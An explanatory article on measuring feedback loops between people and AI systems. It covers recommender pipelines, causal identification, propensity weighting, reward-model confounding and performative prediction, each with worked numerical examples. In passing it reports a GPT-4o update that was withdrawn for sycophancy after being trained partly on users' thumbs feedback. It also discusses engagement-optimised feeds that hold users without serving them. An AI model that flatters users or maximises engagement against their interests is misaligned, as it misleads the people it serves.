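# Measuring and Controlling Feedback Loops Between People and AI Systems

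## How human-AI feedback loops work and why they are hard to observe

In a human-AI feedback loop, an AI system's outputs change what people do, and what they do becomes data for the system's next outputs or its next round of training. Video apps, online shops, music services and chatbots can form such loops. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop between people and recommenders, the programs that pick which posts, products or songs a person sees. A recommender trains on users' choices and then influences their next choices, which go into the next round of training.

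People took advice on what to read or buy long before software gave it, but software can now record both the advice and the response, and retrain on that record with little human involvement. Even with billions of log entries, researchers usually can't tell from the record whether a feed has made its users angrier or a chatbot has made its users more dependent, because of how the feedback loop produces the entries.

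### One turn of the loop

For example, a woman opens a short-video app on the bus. The recommender scores a large number of candidate videos and outputs them as a ranked list. Her exposure is only the videos that reach her screen before she gets off, perhaps a dozen. She watches one about baking bread to the end, presses "like", and flicks past most of the rest.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens to such a "like" in a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One queue collects users' actions. Another collects features, the facts about the user, the video and the moment that the model uses to compute its scores. A program called the joiner matches the two, using a key unique to each request, to produce a training example recording that a person pressed "like" given these facts. A shopper may buy something days after seeing it, so the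 system stores features that have no matching action yet on disk. Non-reactions vastly outnumber reactions, so the system trains on only a sample of the non-reactions and corrects its predictions for the imbalance afterwards. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and adjust the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its scores. Every few minutes they send changed parameters to the machines that serve users. By the bus ride home, the woman's "like" on the bread video may already have changed what she sees and, very slightly, what strangers see.

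Recommenders of 2026 work the same way. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, trains continuously on live streams, using the clicks, long views, follows and gifts of about 400 million users a day in a 30-second sliding window. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that the server that returns ads in the company's advertising system also logs the context and the user's reaction "to close the loop".

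A chatbot's loop has the same stages, but the output and the user's responses take different forms. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to walk out of a family dinner. The output is a few paragraphs of text, and his exposure is the part he reads. He may respond by pressing a thumbs-up button, arguing, rephrasing the question or closing the window. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a feed records which of the visible items a user chooses, while an assistant receives the user's own account of what worries him and can ask for more.

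OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such reactions can reach the next model. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signals. It then ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, and looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' reactions therefore informed both the model's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Feedback forms are common in other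 products too, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) shows examples from Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Outsiders cannot tell from a feedback button whether the clicks are ever used in training.

### Minutes, months and model generations

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed within one conversation, but each reply depends on the messages before it. If a man rejects the chatbot's interpretation of a dinner, it offers another, and his next question depends on that one. Over months of use, a memory feature can carry details from old conversations into new ones. Training changes the parameters between model generations. Li and colleagues distinguish these processes and do not assume that every assistant learns new parameters from each conversation. A claim that a chatbot "learned" to agree with someone could refer to any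 of these processes, and each would need different evidence.

Recommenders update on a different schedule. Their parameters can change during a session. A new generation arrives when engineers redesign the model and, as at ByteDance, train it on historical data, which records behaviour that older recommenders helped to shape.

People also change, learning which phrasings get useful answers and how to work around a chatbot's limits. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) concludes that after a while, the person and the system are each responding to a partner that has changed since they first interacted. People can change even when the system isn't personalised. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment by Google DeepMind, several changes came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

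Feedback given within seconds can also have effects that last for months. A user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after reading it, and the rating may shape a model that millions of people then use for months. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found research on adaptation within an episode, across sessions and over a system's lifetime, but almost nothing that measures the loop itself, meaning whether adaptation helps people and the system work better together over time.

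### Behaviour, preference and considered value

The log of the bus ride records that the woman finished a video and "liked" it, but not what she wanted from the app, let alone what place she thinks it should have in her life. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, asks researchers to separate three things that studies often treat as one. Behaviour is what a person does, such as clicking, viewing or sharing. Preference is what the person wants; it depends on the situation, and impulse and reflection can pull it in different directions. Considered value is what someone would stand by after thinking it over, including commitments and a sense of who they are. A man who spends forty minutes at midnight watching strangers quarrel may have wanted a quick laugh and may believe he should have been asleep, but the log records only the forty minutes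 of viewing.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) says that "to understand what users want, platforms look at what users do," and models what happens when the two conflict. In the model, a platform that observes only engagement can keep people in long sessions from which they get very little, and a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. This is theory, but studies with real users have also found a gap between what people engage with and what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished news that draws engagement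 from news they thought a feed should put first.

Asking people what they want helps only to a point. *Compass* (2026) argues that many users have not worked out what they want from a feed, and that their reflective preferences emerge gradually through use. If so, a survey answer records their preferences at one moment, and months of exposure may already have shaped it. Chatbot logs seem more informative because users put their wishes into words, but a prompt is also behaviour and may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

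Logs can lack detail even as records of behaviour. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) uses records of people opening apps on their phones. Each entry gives only the app and the time, so posting, messaging, idle scrolling and a mistaken tap all look the same.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even if a company logged every swipe and knew every user's preferences, it would still face three difficulties in measuring the feedback loop. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done under another system. The system, its users and the outside world all change together. The data used to measure the loop are also produced by it.

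The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people under a different system or exposure, which no one observes. Three months after the bus ride, the woman bakes every weekend, but she might not have done so if the app had shown the newest videos first. Algorithmic influence is the part of a change in a person that would not have happened under a different system. If she would have stopped after one failed loaf with the other feed, her weekend habit is algorithmic influence. Organic change is the part that would have happened whatever the system did, such as a first-time father starting to look at prams.

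The definition of influence is incomplete until we specify which "different system" we are comparing against. Influence relative to a newest-first feed is a different quantity from influence relative to no feed at all. If a claim that an algorithm changed people doesn't state the alternative, the size of the change is undefined.

Cause can also run in both directions. Li and colleagues observe that if someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both. Researchers usually address this by randomly assigning people to different systems and comparing the groups. This gives an average effect but can't show how any one person would have fared with a different system, and feedback loops make the comparison harder. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), it is difficult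 to stop people in the two groups from interacting, and researchers would have to track how outcomes change every time the recommender retrains. A month-long trial also measures only the part of the loop that occurs during that month.

### Everything moves at once

User adaptation is a lasting change in how people use, judge or respond to a system as a result of experience with it or with similar systems. For example, a student who gets a few wrong answers from a chatbot stops asking it to check her sums and asks it only to explain methods. The chatbot's average rating may then go up although it is no better at arithmetic. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can score higher in this way, without improving on any given prompt, because users move towards easier ones. Adaptation can also hide an improvement. If the next version can do the sums, the student won't find out because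 she no longer asks, and a test of the new version may at first show no gain.

Meanwhile, the provider may have replaced the model, the exams may have ended, and a competitor may have released something better. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), when users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the model behind the product name can have changed, and so can the people complaining and the questions they ask. Any of these changes could produce the same downward trend. A trend among users also doesn't show that any individual has changed, because the newcomers may be different people from those who came before. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats individual learning as an assumption to test.

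### Data that the system helped to make

Algorithmic confounding is the error of treating behaviour that a system's earlier outputs have shaped as evidence of independent preferences. For example, a music service plays the same band every evening while a man cooks. He doesn't skip the music because he doesn't mind the band and his hands are covered in flour. An analyst sees thirty evenings of uninterrupted listening and concludes that he is a fan, so the service plays him more of the band.

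*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) explains why the word "confounding" fits feedback loops in recommendation systems. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes it hard to tell how much one affects the other. A listener's tastes influence today's recommendations through his past choices, and they also directly influence what he plays today. When he plays a recommended song, the log does not show how much the recommendation contributed to that choice. The log entries may be equally consistent with the system having discovered his taste or having created it.

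The same problem affects evaluation. Engineers often test a new recommender on held-out data, which are records not used in training. Chaney and colleagues point out that if those records come from people who were using the old recommender, the test favours systems that resemble it. Kuaishou's advertising engineers faced a related limit. The ads that users had seen provided too little training data, and trying unfamiliar ads on live users hurt performance, so the engineers built a reward model to score ads that the system might have shown. But they trained the reward model on real exposures, so its scores for unseen ads depend on what earlier versions of the system showed. In *TAGR* (2026), a newer system for live-stream advertising at the same company, the model that generates candidates and the model that rates them both update from the same stream of data.

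Feedback loops can change more than what people click on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which a decision changes a person's characteristics or the outcome being predicted, and others in which earlier predictions determine which data reach the next model. In another kind of loop, a group's share of the data shrinks each round until, in extreme cases, the group disappears. Generative models can also create a loop when their outputs become training text. This may reduce diversity or quality, a loss researchers call model collapse.

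### Holes in the record

Real records are much less complete than the log imagined above. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the data available to researchers typically include users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, or how often the platform retrains. A usable record would show, for every turn of the loop, what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the system retrained on those reactions. Companies can log much of this, as Kuaishou does, but they rarely publish it.

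Developers can update a model without announcing it. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 change to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle. It was one of five major updates in about a year, all under the same model name. If a researcher had compared ChatGPT conversations from two months of that year and assumed that the same name meant the same system, they would have attributed changes caused by the model to its users.

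Following one person over time is difficult. In the public voting data that Chen and colleagues use, the voter identifier is derived from a network address, so a family sharing one connection can look like a single voter, and someone who votes at home and then at work can look like two. The users in public collections of chatbot conversations may also be atypical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* finds that WildChat, one such collection, overrepresents heavy users and that a large share of its traffic resembles automated requests more than conversation.

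The loop's effects are also hard to measure when users leave. In ByteDance's design, the model's entry for a user expires after a set period of inactivity, and users who appear only a handful of times may never get one. This saves memory, and Liu and colleagues reason that stale entries contribute little to the model's predictions. But the people who gave up on the app may be the ones it affected most, and average satisfaction among the remaining users can rise just because those people left.

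## What can be learned from interaction logs

A log can show that people clicked more and more on one topic without showing why. A small model makes the difficulty exact. Let p be the chance that a user clicks an item on topic A, and let e be the share of the feed that the system gives to topic A. From one week to the next,

p(t+1) = p(t) + a(e − p(t)) + d(t).

The middle term is algorithmic influence, which moves the user a fraction a of the way towards the feed's content each week. The last term, d(t), is organic change.

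Suppose the feed shows only topic A, so e = 1, and the click rate starts at 0.50. If only influence changes the rate, with a = 0.2 and d = 0, it rises to 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 in the first week and 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 in the second. If all the change is organic, with a = 0 and d = 0.10 in the first week and 0.08 in the second, the rate also rises to 0.60 and then 0.68. An even mixture (a = 0.1, with d = 0.05 and then 0.04) gives the same rates. Even with a complete and accurate click log, the company could not tell which of these three cases produced the rise.

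Now suppose the company had picked some users at random at the start and given them a balanced feed, with e = 0.5.

| What is at work | Click rate, feed all topic A | Click rate, balanced feed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.50, 0.60, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Organic change only | 0.50, 0.60, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.68 |
| Half of each | 0.50, 0.60, 0.68 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.585 |

The balanced group distinguishes the three worlds at once, but a longer log of the original feed would not. Influence alone would bring the rate to 0.744 in the third week, and so would an organic change of 0.064. Whatever curve the log showed, some sequence of organic changes could produce it.

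An analyst without a random group can still get an answer by assuming something about d. If organic change is the same every week, the two weekly rises of 0.10 and 0.08 give two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is a = 0.2 and d = 0. But the analyst gets that solution in all three worlds, including the one where the feed had no influence, so the answer comes from the assumption.

More elaborate methods also rely on assumptions to draw conclusions from logs. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) reports a method for recovering people's intrinsic preferences from a single snapshot of a ratings table, without knowing the order in which the ratings arrived, provided that certain assumptions about the loop hold. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives conditions under which a person's initial preferences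 can be inferred from their reactions to recommendations, in a model where people drift towards content they are already inclined to like. These results hold for the assumed models, but a given audience may not behave like either one, and the example above shows how badly wrong a plausible assumption can be.

### Two conditions for a causal reading

An effect is "identified" if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. An analyst can identify the effect of showing an item from a log if two conditions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that nothing unrecorded influences both what the system shows and how the user reacts. The second, positivity, is that every option has some chance of being shown to every kind of user. When both hold, who saw what depends only on chance among users who are alike in all the recorded respects that matter, so the analyst can compare them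 as if in an experiment.

Personalisation makes both conditions harder to meet. Users' tastes shape both what they see and how they react, which is the confounding described earlier. As the system's predictions improve, fewer users see anything that doesn't suit them, until some users have no chance of seeing certain items. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes the resulting logs as "missing not at random", meaning that whether a reaction is missing is related to what it would have been.

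Recommenders have one advantage over the hospitals and labour markets where these methods were developed. A doctor may choose a treatment because of an impression that nobody wrote down, whereas everything that leads to a recommendation passes through a computer. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, accept that this should make hidden common causes impossible, but describe how ordinary engineering reintroduces them.

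In their main example, a system recommends items at random on day 0. On day 1 it chooses items using one fact about each user, say age. On day 2 the engineers add another fact, say whether the user has a baby, and clicks go up. They then decide the second fact isn't worth the extra computation and go back to the age-only model, which they train on day 2's log. But on day 2 the system showed prams to thirty-year-olds with babies and to hardly any other thirty-year-olds. In that log, thirty-year-olds who saw prams clicked on them, so on day 3 the age-only model shows prams to thirty-year-olds in general. The same procedure worked on day 1, but it fails now because the log comes from a system that used a fact the new model ignores.

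In Merkov and colleagues' simulation, the click rate dips on day 3 and recovers on day 4, once the model trains on the age-only system's log. But if the company runs the two versions side by side and trains both on their pooled logs, the error lowers the simpler version's click rate for as long as the test lasts, making that version look worse than it is. (A later section covers tests whose groups share data.) Training each version on its own log removes the error but leaves each with less data. A similar problem arises when one team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases from different facts about the same users, because each model then omits information that helped determine what people saw. These simulations have only a handful of variables, so they show how the error arises but not how much it affects real companies.

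### Inverse propensity weighting

The standard correction uses propensity, the probability that the system shows a given item in a given context. Suppose 1,000 of a music service's 2,000 users are fans of a certain band. The service shows the band's new song to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each of the other users with probability 0.1. Half of the fans who see the song click on it, and so do a tenth of the other users who see it.

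About 900 fans see the song and 450 click. About 100 of the others see it and 10 click. The log records 460 clicks from 1,000 showings, a rate of 0.46. If the service had shown the song to everyone, 500 fans and 100 others would have clicked, which is 600 out of 2,000, or 0.30. The logged rate is about 50% higher than the true rate because 90% of the people who saw the song are fans.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the person would see the song. A fan's click counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 clicks. A non-fan's click counts as 1/0.1, or 10 clicks, because each non-fan who saw the song represents ten non-fans. The weighted total is 450/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 600. Dividing by the 2,000 users gives 0.30, the correct answer.

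The method doesn't require a theory of why people click, but it depends heavily on rare events. If 15 non-fans happen to click instead of 10, the estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.325. If the service shows the song to non-fans with probability 0.001, about one of them will see it. Roughly nine times in ten, no non-fan will click and the estimate will be about 0.25. When one does, that click counts as a thousand and the estimate jumps to about 0.75. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.30, but no single one is close to that. If the probability is exactly zero, the estimate settles at 0.25 and more data won't correct it. Companies can prevent this by showing some items at random, but this makes the recommendations worse.

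Another weakness is that many logs don't contain the propensities, so analysts estimate them. Public datasets often lack information about users too, so a common shortcut is to give every user the same propensity for a given item. In the example, half of all users saw the song, so the shortcut sets the propensity at 0.5 and counts every click twice. The weighted estimate is therefore 920/2,000 = 0.46, the same as the raw figure.

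Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the usual checks cannot catch this mistake for any new recommendation rule being evaluated. One check is whether the weights average 1 across the log. In the example, 1,000 showings with a weight of 2, spread over 2,000 users, average exactly 1. The correct weights also average 1, so this check cannot distinguish the two.

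Their simulation shows how the mistake can reverse a decision. One item pleases 70% of all users, and another pleases everyone in a niche and nobody outside it. The system usually gives each person the item that suits them. If the niche is 40% of users and the system picks the wrong item a tenth of the time, the niche item succeeds in about 86% of its showings. It therefore looks like the better item to show everyone, though it would please only 40% of them. Across two million simulated records, weighting with estimated propensities repeatedly led to the wrong choice. It led to the right one only when the system's choices were close to random and there was little to correct.

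### Old logs and new recommenders

Researchers who can't try a new recommender on live users usually test it on an older system's logs. This favours recommenders that resemble the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a few heavily exposed items can determine the result of such a test.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend within groups of data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Jadidinejad and colleagues illustrate it with a medical study in which kidney stone treatment A did better than treatment B on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%), but worse overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had mostly used A for the large stones, which are harder to treat.

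One study compared two standard recommendation algorithms, BPR and WMF, on one million film ratings from the public MovieLens dataset. Each algorithm's score measured how high it ranked the films that a user had rated well, with 1 as a perfect score. BPR scored higher overall, 0.373 to 0.369, a statistically significant difference. The test ratings were then split into two groups by the films' estimated exposure. WMF scored higher in the group containing 99% of the ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's overall lead came from the remaining 1%, which covered only four films and where it scored 0.695 to WMF's 0.418.

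This pattern is looser than the kidney-stone case, because each algorithm does better on one of the groups. Scoring higher on 99% of ratings also doesn't prove that WMF is better, since MovieLens has no record of what people would have thought of films picked at random. Two other datasets do have some data of this kind. In the Yahoo! music dataset, 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. The differences between BPR and another algorithm, MF, were tiny, but their order reversed. BPR scored higher on the ordinary log (0.270 to 0.266), and MF scored higher on the random songs (0.172 to 0.169).

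In a broader and more informative comparison, Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 versions of the algorithms on the ordinary logs and again on the random items, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. On the Yahoo! data, agreement was 0.62 with the usual test, 0.64 with inverse propensity weighting, and 0.71 with their own method, which scores high-exposure and low-exposure items separately and averages the results, weighted by group size. On a small shopping dataset, where crowdworkers chose coats, the figures were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.28. Leaving out the most exposed items raised agreement on the coat data to 0.51.

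The usual test was a mediocre guide on one dataset and nearly useless on the other, and weighting barely improved it. Inaccurate propensities may be part of the reason. None of the datasets recorded them, so the researchers estimated them from each item's popularity and assumed they were the same for every user. Jeunen and London specifically criticise this assumption because it ignores the personalisation that caused the problem.

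### Logging what the system could have shown

These difficulties come largely from reconstructing choices that the system could have recorded when it made them. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (July 2026), Athey, Imbens and Ji of Stanford propose a way to record them. They note that modern recommenders and chatbots choose partly at random, which makes each choice a tiny experiment on one person. To use these experiments, the company would log at least one item that the user could have seen but didn't, and how likely the system was to choose that item relative to the one the user saw.

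Suppose a company wants to know whether a warm tone makes people write back to its chatbot. It has 1,000 talkative users, who write back 60% of the time, and 1,000 brisk ones, who write back 20% of the time. Tone makes no difference to either kind, and the company's log doesn't record who is talkative. For each user, the chatbot drafts two replies in a style intended to suit that user and sends one at random. Both drafts are warm for 800 of the talkative users and plain for 800 of the brisk ones. For the other 200 of each kind, one draft is warm and the other is plain.

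Directly comparing people who received warm replies with people who received plain ones is badly misleading here, because the first group contains far more talkative people. Of the 1,000 people who received a warm reply, 900 are talkative, and 56% of the whole group write back. Of the 1,000 who received a plain reply, 100 are talkative, and 24% of the whole group write back. The comparison therefore makes warmth appear to more than double the share of people who write back.

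The proposed method looks at the drafts that the chatbot didn't send:

1. It sets aside every user whose two drafts had the same tone. Chance could not have changed the tone that these people received, so they carry no information about it.
2. It divides the remaining 400 users by which draft they got. Because the chatbot sent one at random, about 100 talkative and 100 brisk users fall on each side.
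3. It compares the two sides. On each, 80 out of 200 people write back, so the estimated effect of warmth is zero, which is correct.

The analyst did not need to know who was talkative or how the chatbot chose its drafts, because whatever made these two drafts candidates for this person applies equally to both.

The relative probability of the two drafts matters when they are not equally likely to be sent. If the chatbot sends the warm draft to talkative users with probability 0.8 and to brisk users with probability 0.2, comparing responses among the users with mixed drafts also gives a false result, with a response rate of 52% for the warm draft and 28% for the other. Dividing each response by the probability of the draft that the person received brings both rates back to 40%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, applied to two known alternatives instead of a catalogue of millions,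 where the probability of any one item may be tiny.

Researchers can also use the unsent draft to test other kinds of analysis. People cannot react to a message they never saw, so if the tone of the unsent draft helps predict whether they write back, the system's selection of users is biasing the analysis.

The estimate measures the effect of getting the warmer draft, including the effects of any other differences that come with warmth. If the chatbot's warm drafts are also longer and contain more questions, the estimate includes the effects of length and questions too. Athey and colleagues call it a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, which is the average effect of getting the version with more of the feature, as the algorithm produces it, among people for whom both versions were possible. This is the number a company needs when deciding whether to favour the warmer of two drafts.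 A psychologist studying warmth by itself could get closer to its effect only by using pairs that differ in tone but match in length, questions and anything else that matters.

Chatbots suit the method because they generate text by random sampling. Some providers return the log-probability of each response, which measures how likely the model was to produce that exact text. Athey and colleagues propose requesting a second response to the same prompt and using the two log-probabilities to calculate how likely one response was relative to the other. This doubles the cost of each exchange studied. However, the weights given to the two responses must reflect how the pair was produced. If the model generates both independently in the same way and the user sees the first, each was equally likely to come first, however unusual its wording, so they should get equal weight.

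Where log-probabilities are unavailable, the analyst can rerun the same prompt many times and count how often the feature appears. In one version, the analyst continues until the tone the user received has come up a fixed number of times. If it takes 20 runs to get five warm replies, the estimated weight for a warm reply is 20/5 = 4, corresponding to a probability of one in four. This works only if the model, the prompt and the sampling settings are unchanged. As a simple check, among users for whom 70% of the reruns are warm, about 70% should have received a warm reply. Recommenders are harder to rerun, since some of them change their parameters every few minutes. A system that always shows its top-scoring item has no randomness for the analyst to use, even if it logs the runner-up.

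Athey and colleagues support this with proofs and a calculated example, but have not yet tested the method on data from a working product. The method also leaves out slow change in the user, which matters most for a feedback loop. Suppose six months of warm replies have made a man more dependent on a chatbot. He is equally dependent whether he reads today's warm draft or today's plain one, so comparing his reactions to the two drafts cancels out his dependence along with everything else about him. In terms of the equation at the start of this section, the method compares reactions at one value of p but does not measure a, the pull that moved p there. Athey and colleagues state that their argument does not deal with dependence on history.

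One reply among hundreds will rarely have a detectable effect on a later outcome, such as whether the man still uses the chatbot in a month. The effects of single replies also need not add up to the effect of receiving them all. To measure slow change, researchers have to give different people different exposure for the whole period, as with the balanced feed above.

### Preference data for language models

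The same two conditions apply to the data used to teach chatbots which answers people like. Developers often collect these data by showing a user two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot further.

Because the same person judges both responses, differences in how generous or harsh people are largely cancel out. Problems arise when the reward model uses one person's choices to score answers to other people's questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that users usually write the prompts whose answers they judge, so whatever leads a person to ask a question may also affect which answers they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and receive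 answers full of jargon, which they like because of their expertise. A reward model trained without information about the user may then learn to favour jargon in all medical answers, so that a patient who asks about the same condition gets an answer written for an expert.

Positivity fails here because nearly every prompt and response is unique and usually only one person judges it. Reward models avoid this problem by treating texts as combinations of underlying features, such as truthfulness, length and tone. Positivity then requires only that every combination of features appear, but some rarely do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the consequences with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They made the preference depend on both scores, with more weight on instruction following, and varied how closely the two were correlated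 in the training data.

When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two features conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation in the whole dataset is 0.63. A developer who tested the reward model only on held-out examples from the same source would see almost none of this loss.

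A second experiment introduced the confounding deliberately. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, has one part in which people asked for help and judged which response was more helpful, and another in which they tried to provoke bad behaviour and judged which response was less harmful. The criterion people used therefore matches the type of prompt they wrote. The researchers used an existing version of the data with artificial labels for the missing combinations to test whether a reward model could predict, for instance, which response to a harmful request someone focused on helpfulness would prefer. When criterion and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three designs of reward model scored just below 55% on the mismatched cases. Every design improved as the training data included more mismatches. The best design, which was trained not to use information about the prompt type, also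 did noticeably better than a standard design when the confounding was strong, though it could not make up for combinations that were missing altogether.

That experiment was easier than working with real chat logs, because the models were told what each user was looking for, which a log rarely records. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from earlier conversations. A feedback loop complicates this inference, because the AI's earlier answers may also have shaped those conversations. User adaptation can also reduce the evidence available. If medical experts stop asking a chatbot medical questions, the next round of preference data will contain only laypeople's judgements of its medical answers.

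Assigning prompts to people at random would break the link between what they ask and what they like, and the two researchers regard random allocation across a representative group as the gold standard. But people would then be judging answers to questions they had no reason to ask. For example, someone who has never had to work out a child's dose of medicine may prefer the answer that reads better.

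## Mathematical models and simulations of the loop

In the weekly equation of the previous section, the user changed while the feed stayed the same. Mathematical models and simulations can track changes in both over many rounds of retraining. Researchers can also use them to rerun the same users under a different system, which is impossible with logged data. But the researcher has to specify how people react, and the results depend on that choice.

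### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The rule D gives the population's reaction to every possible model. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on a single record z. Their theory rests on three definitions:

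- The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it causes, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).
- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it causes. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all possible models.

Suppose a video app must decide how strongly to promote baking videos. Let θ be the strength of the promotion and z a user's interest in baking. Promotion earns the app θz but costs it θ²/2 because it displaces other videos. The loss is the cost minus the earnings, θ²/2 − θz, so a negative loss is a profit. Users' average interest is 1 without promotion, and each unit of promotion raises it by 0.25, so the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ.

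If average interest is m, the loss is lowest at θ = m. Each retraining therefore sets the promotion equal to the interest the company has just measured. Starting from no promotion, the company measures an interest of 1 and sets θ to 1. That raises interest to 1.25, so the next retraining sets θ to 1.25, and so on.

| Model | Promotion θ | Average interest it causes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
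| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First retraining | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Second retraining | 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| Third retraining | 1.3125 | 1.328 | −0.882 |
| Stable point | 1.333 | 1.333 | −0.889 |
| Optimum | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

Retraining settles at θ = 1.33, where the promotion matches the interest that results from it. The optimum is higher, because substituting 1 + 0.25θ for z gives a performative risk of 0.25θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2. At that level the company promotes baking more than its users' interest of 1.5 would justify, but this lowers the risk because the promotion itself creates part of the interest. Retraining does not settle at this optimum because each round treats the current interest as fixed. A company that started at 2 and retrained would move to 1.5, then 1.375, and continue towards 1.33.

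At the stable point, a quarter of the users' interest (0.33 out of 1.33) exists only because of the promotion. The company's measurements no longer change from one retraining to the next, so a loop that has settled can look like a system with no influence. Both definitions also use the company's own loss, so neither accounts for whether users are glad to have become more interested in baking.

### When retraining settles

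Retraining settles in this example because people react only mildly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result using three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) measures how sensitive the population is. If two models differ by a distance of 1, the data they cause differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other.
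- β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the model or a record changes by 1, the slope changes by at most β.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it must rise on either side of the best model.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Two models a distance 1 apart cause data that differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most βε/γ. When βε/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the two models closer together, and the gap shrinks toward zero. In the baking example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. If ε were 1.25, the promotion would go from 0 to 1, 2.25 and 3.81, and keep growing.

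Strong reactions can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic can behave similarly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes drivers leaving a concert who all take the road their navigation app predicts will be fastest, and so block it.

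The theorem assumes unlimited data from each round. For retraining on finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of features in each record. They prove a similar result, under a stricter limit on ε, for models that take one small step at a time instead of retraining fully, which is closer to the continuous updates at ByteDance and Kuaishou. But the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the minimum curvature that the theorem needs, so it doesn't guarantee that a modern recommender or chatbot will settle. The theorem does show that how strongly people react to the model matters relative to the curvature of the loss.

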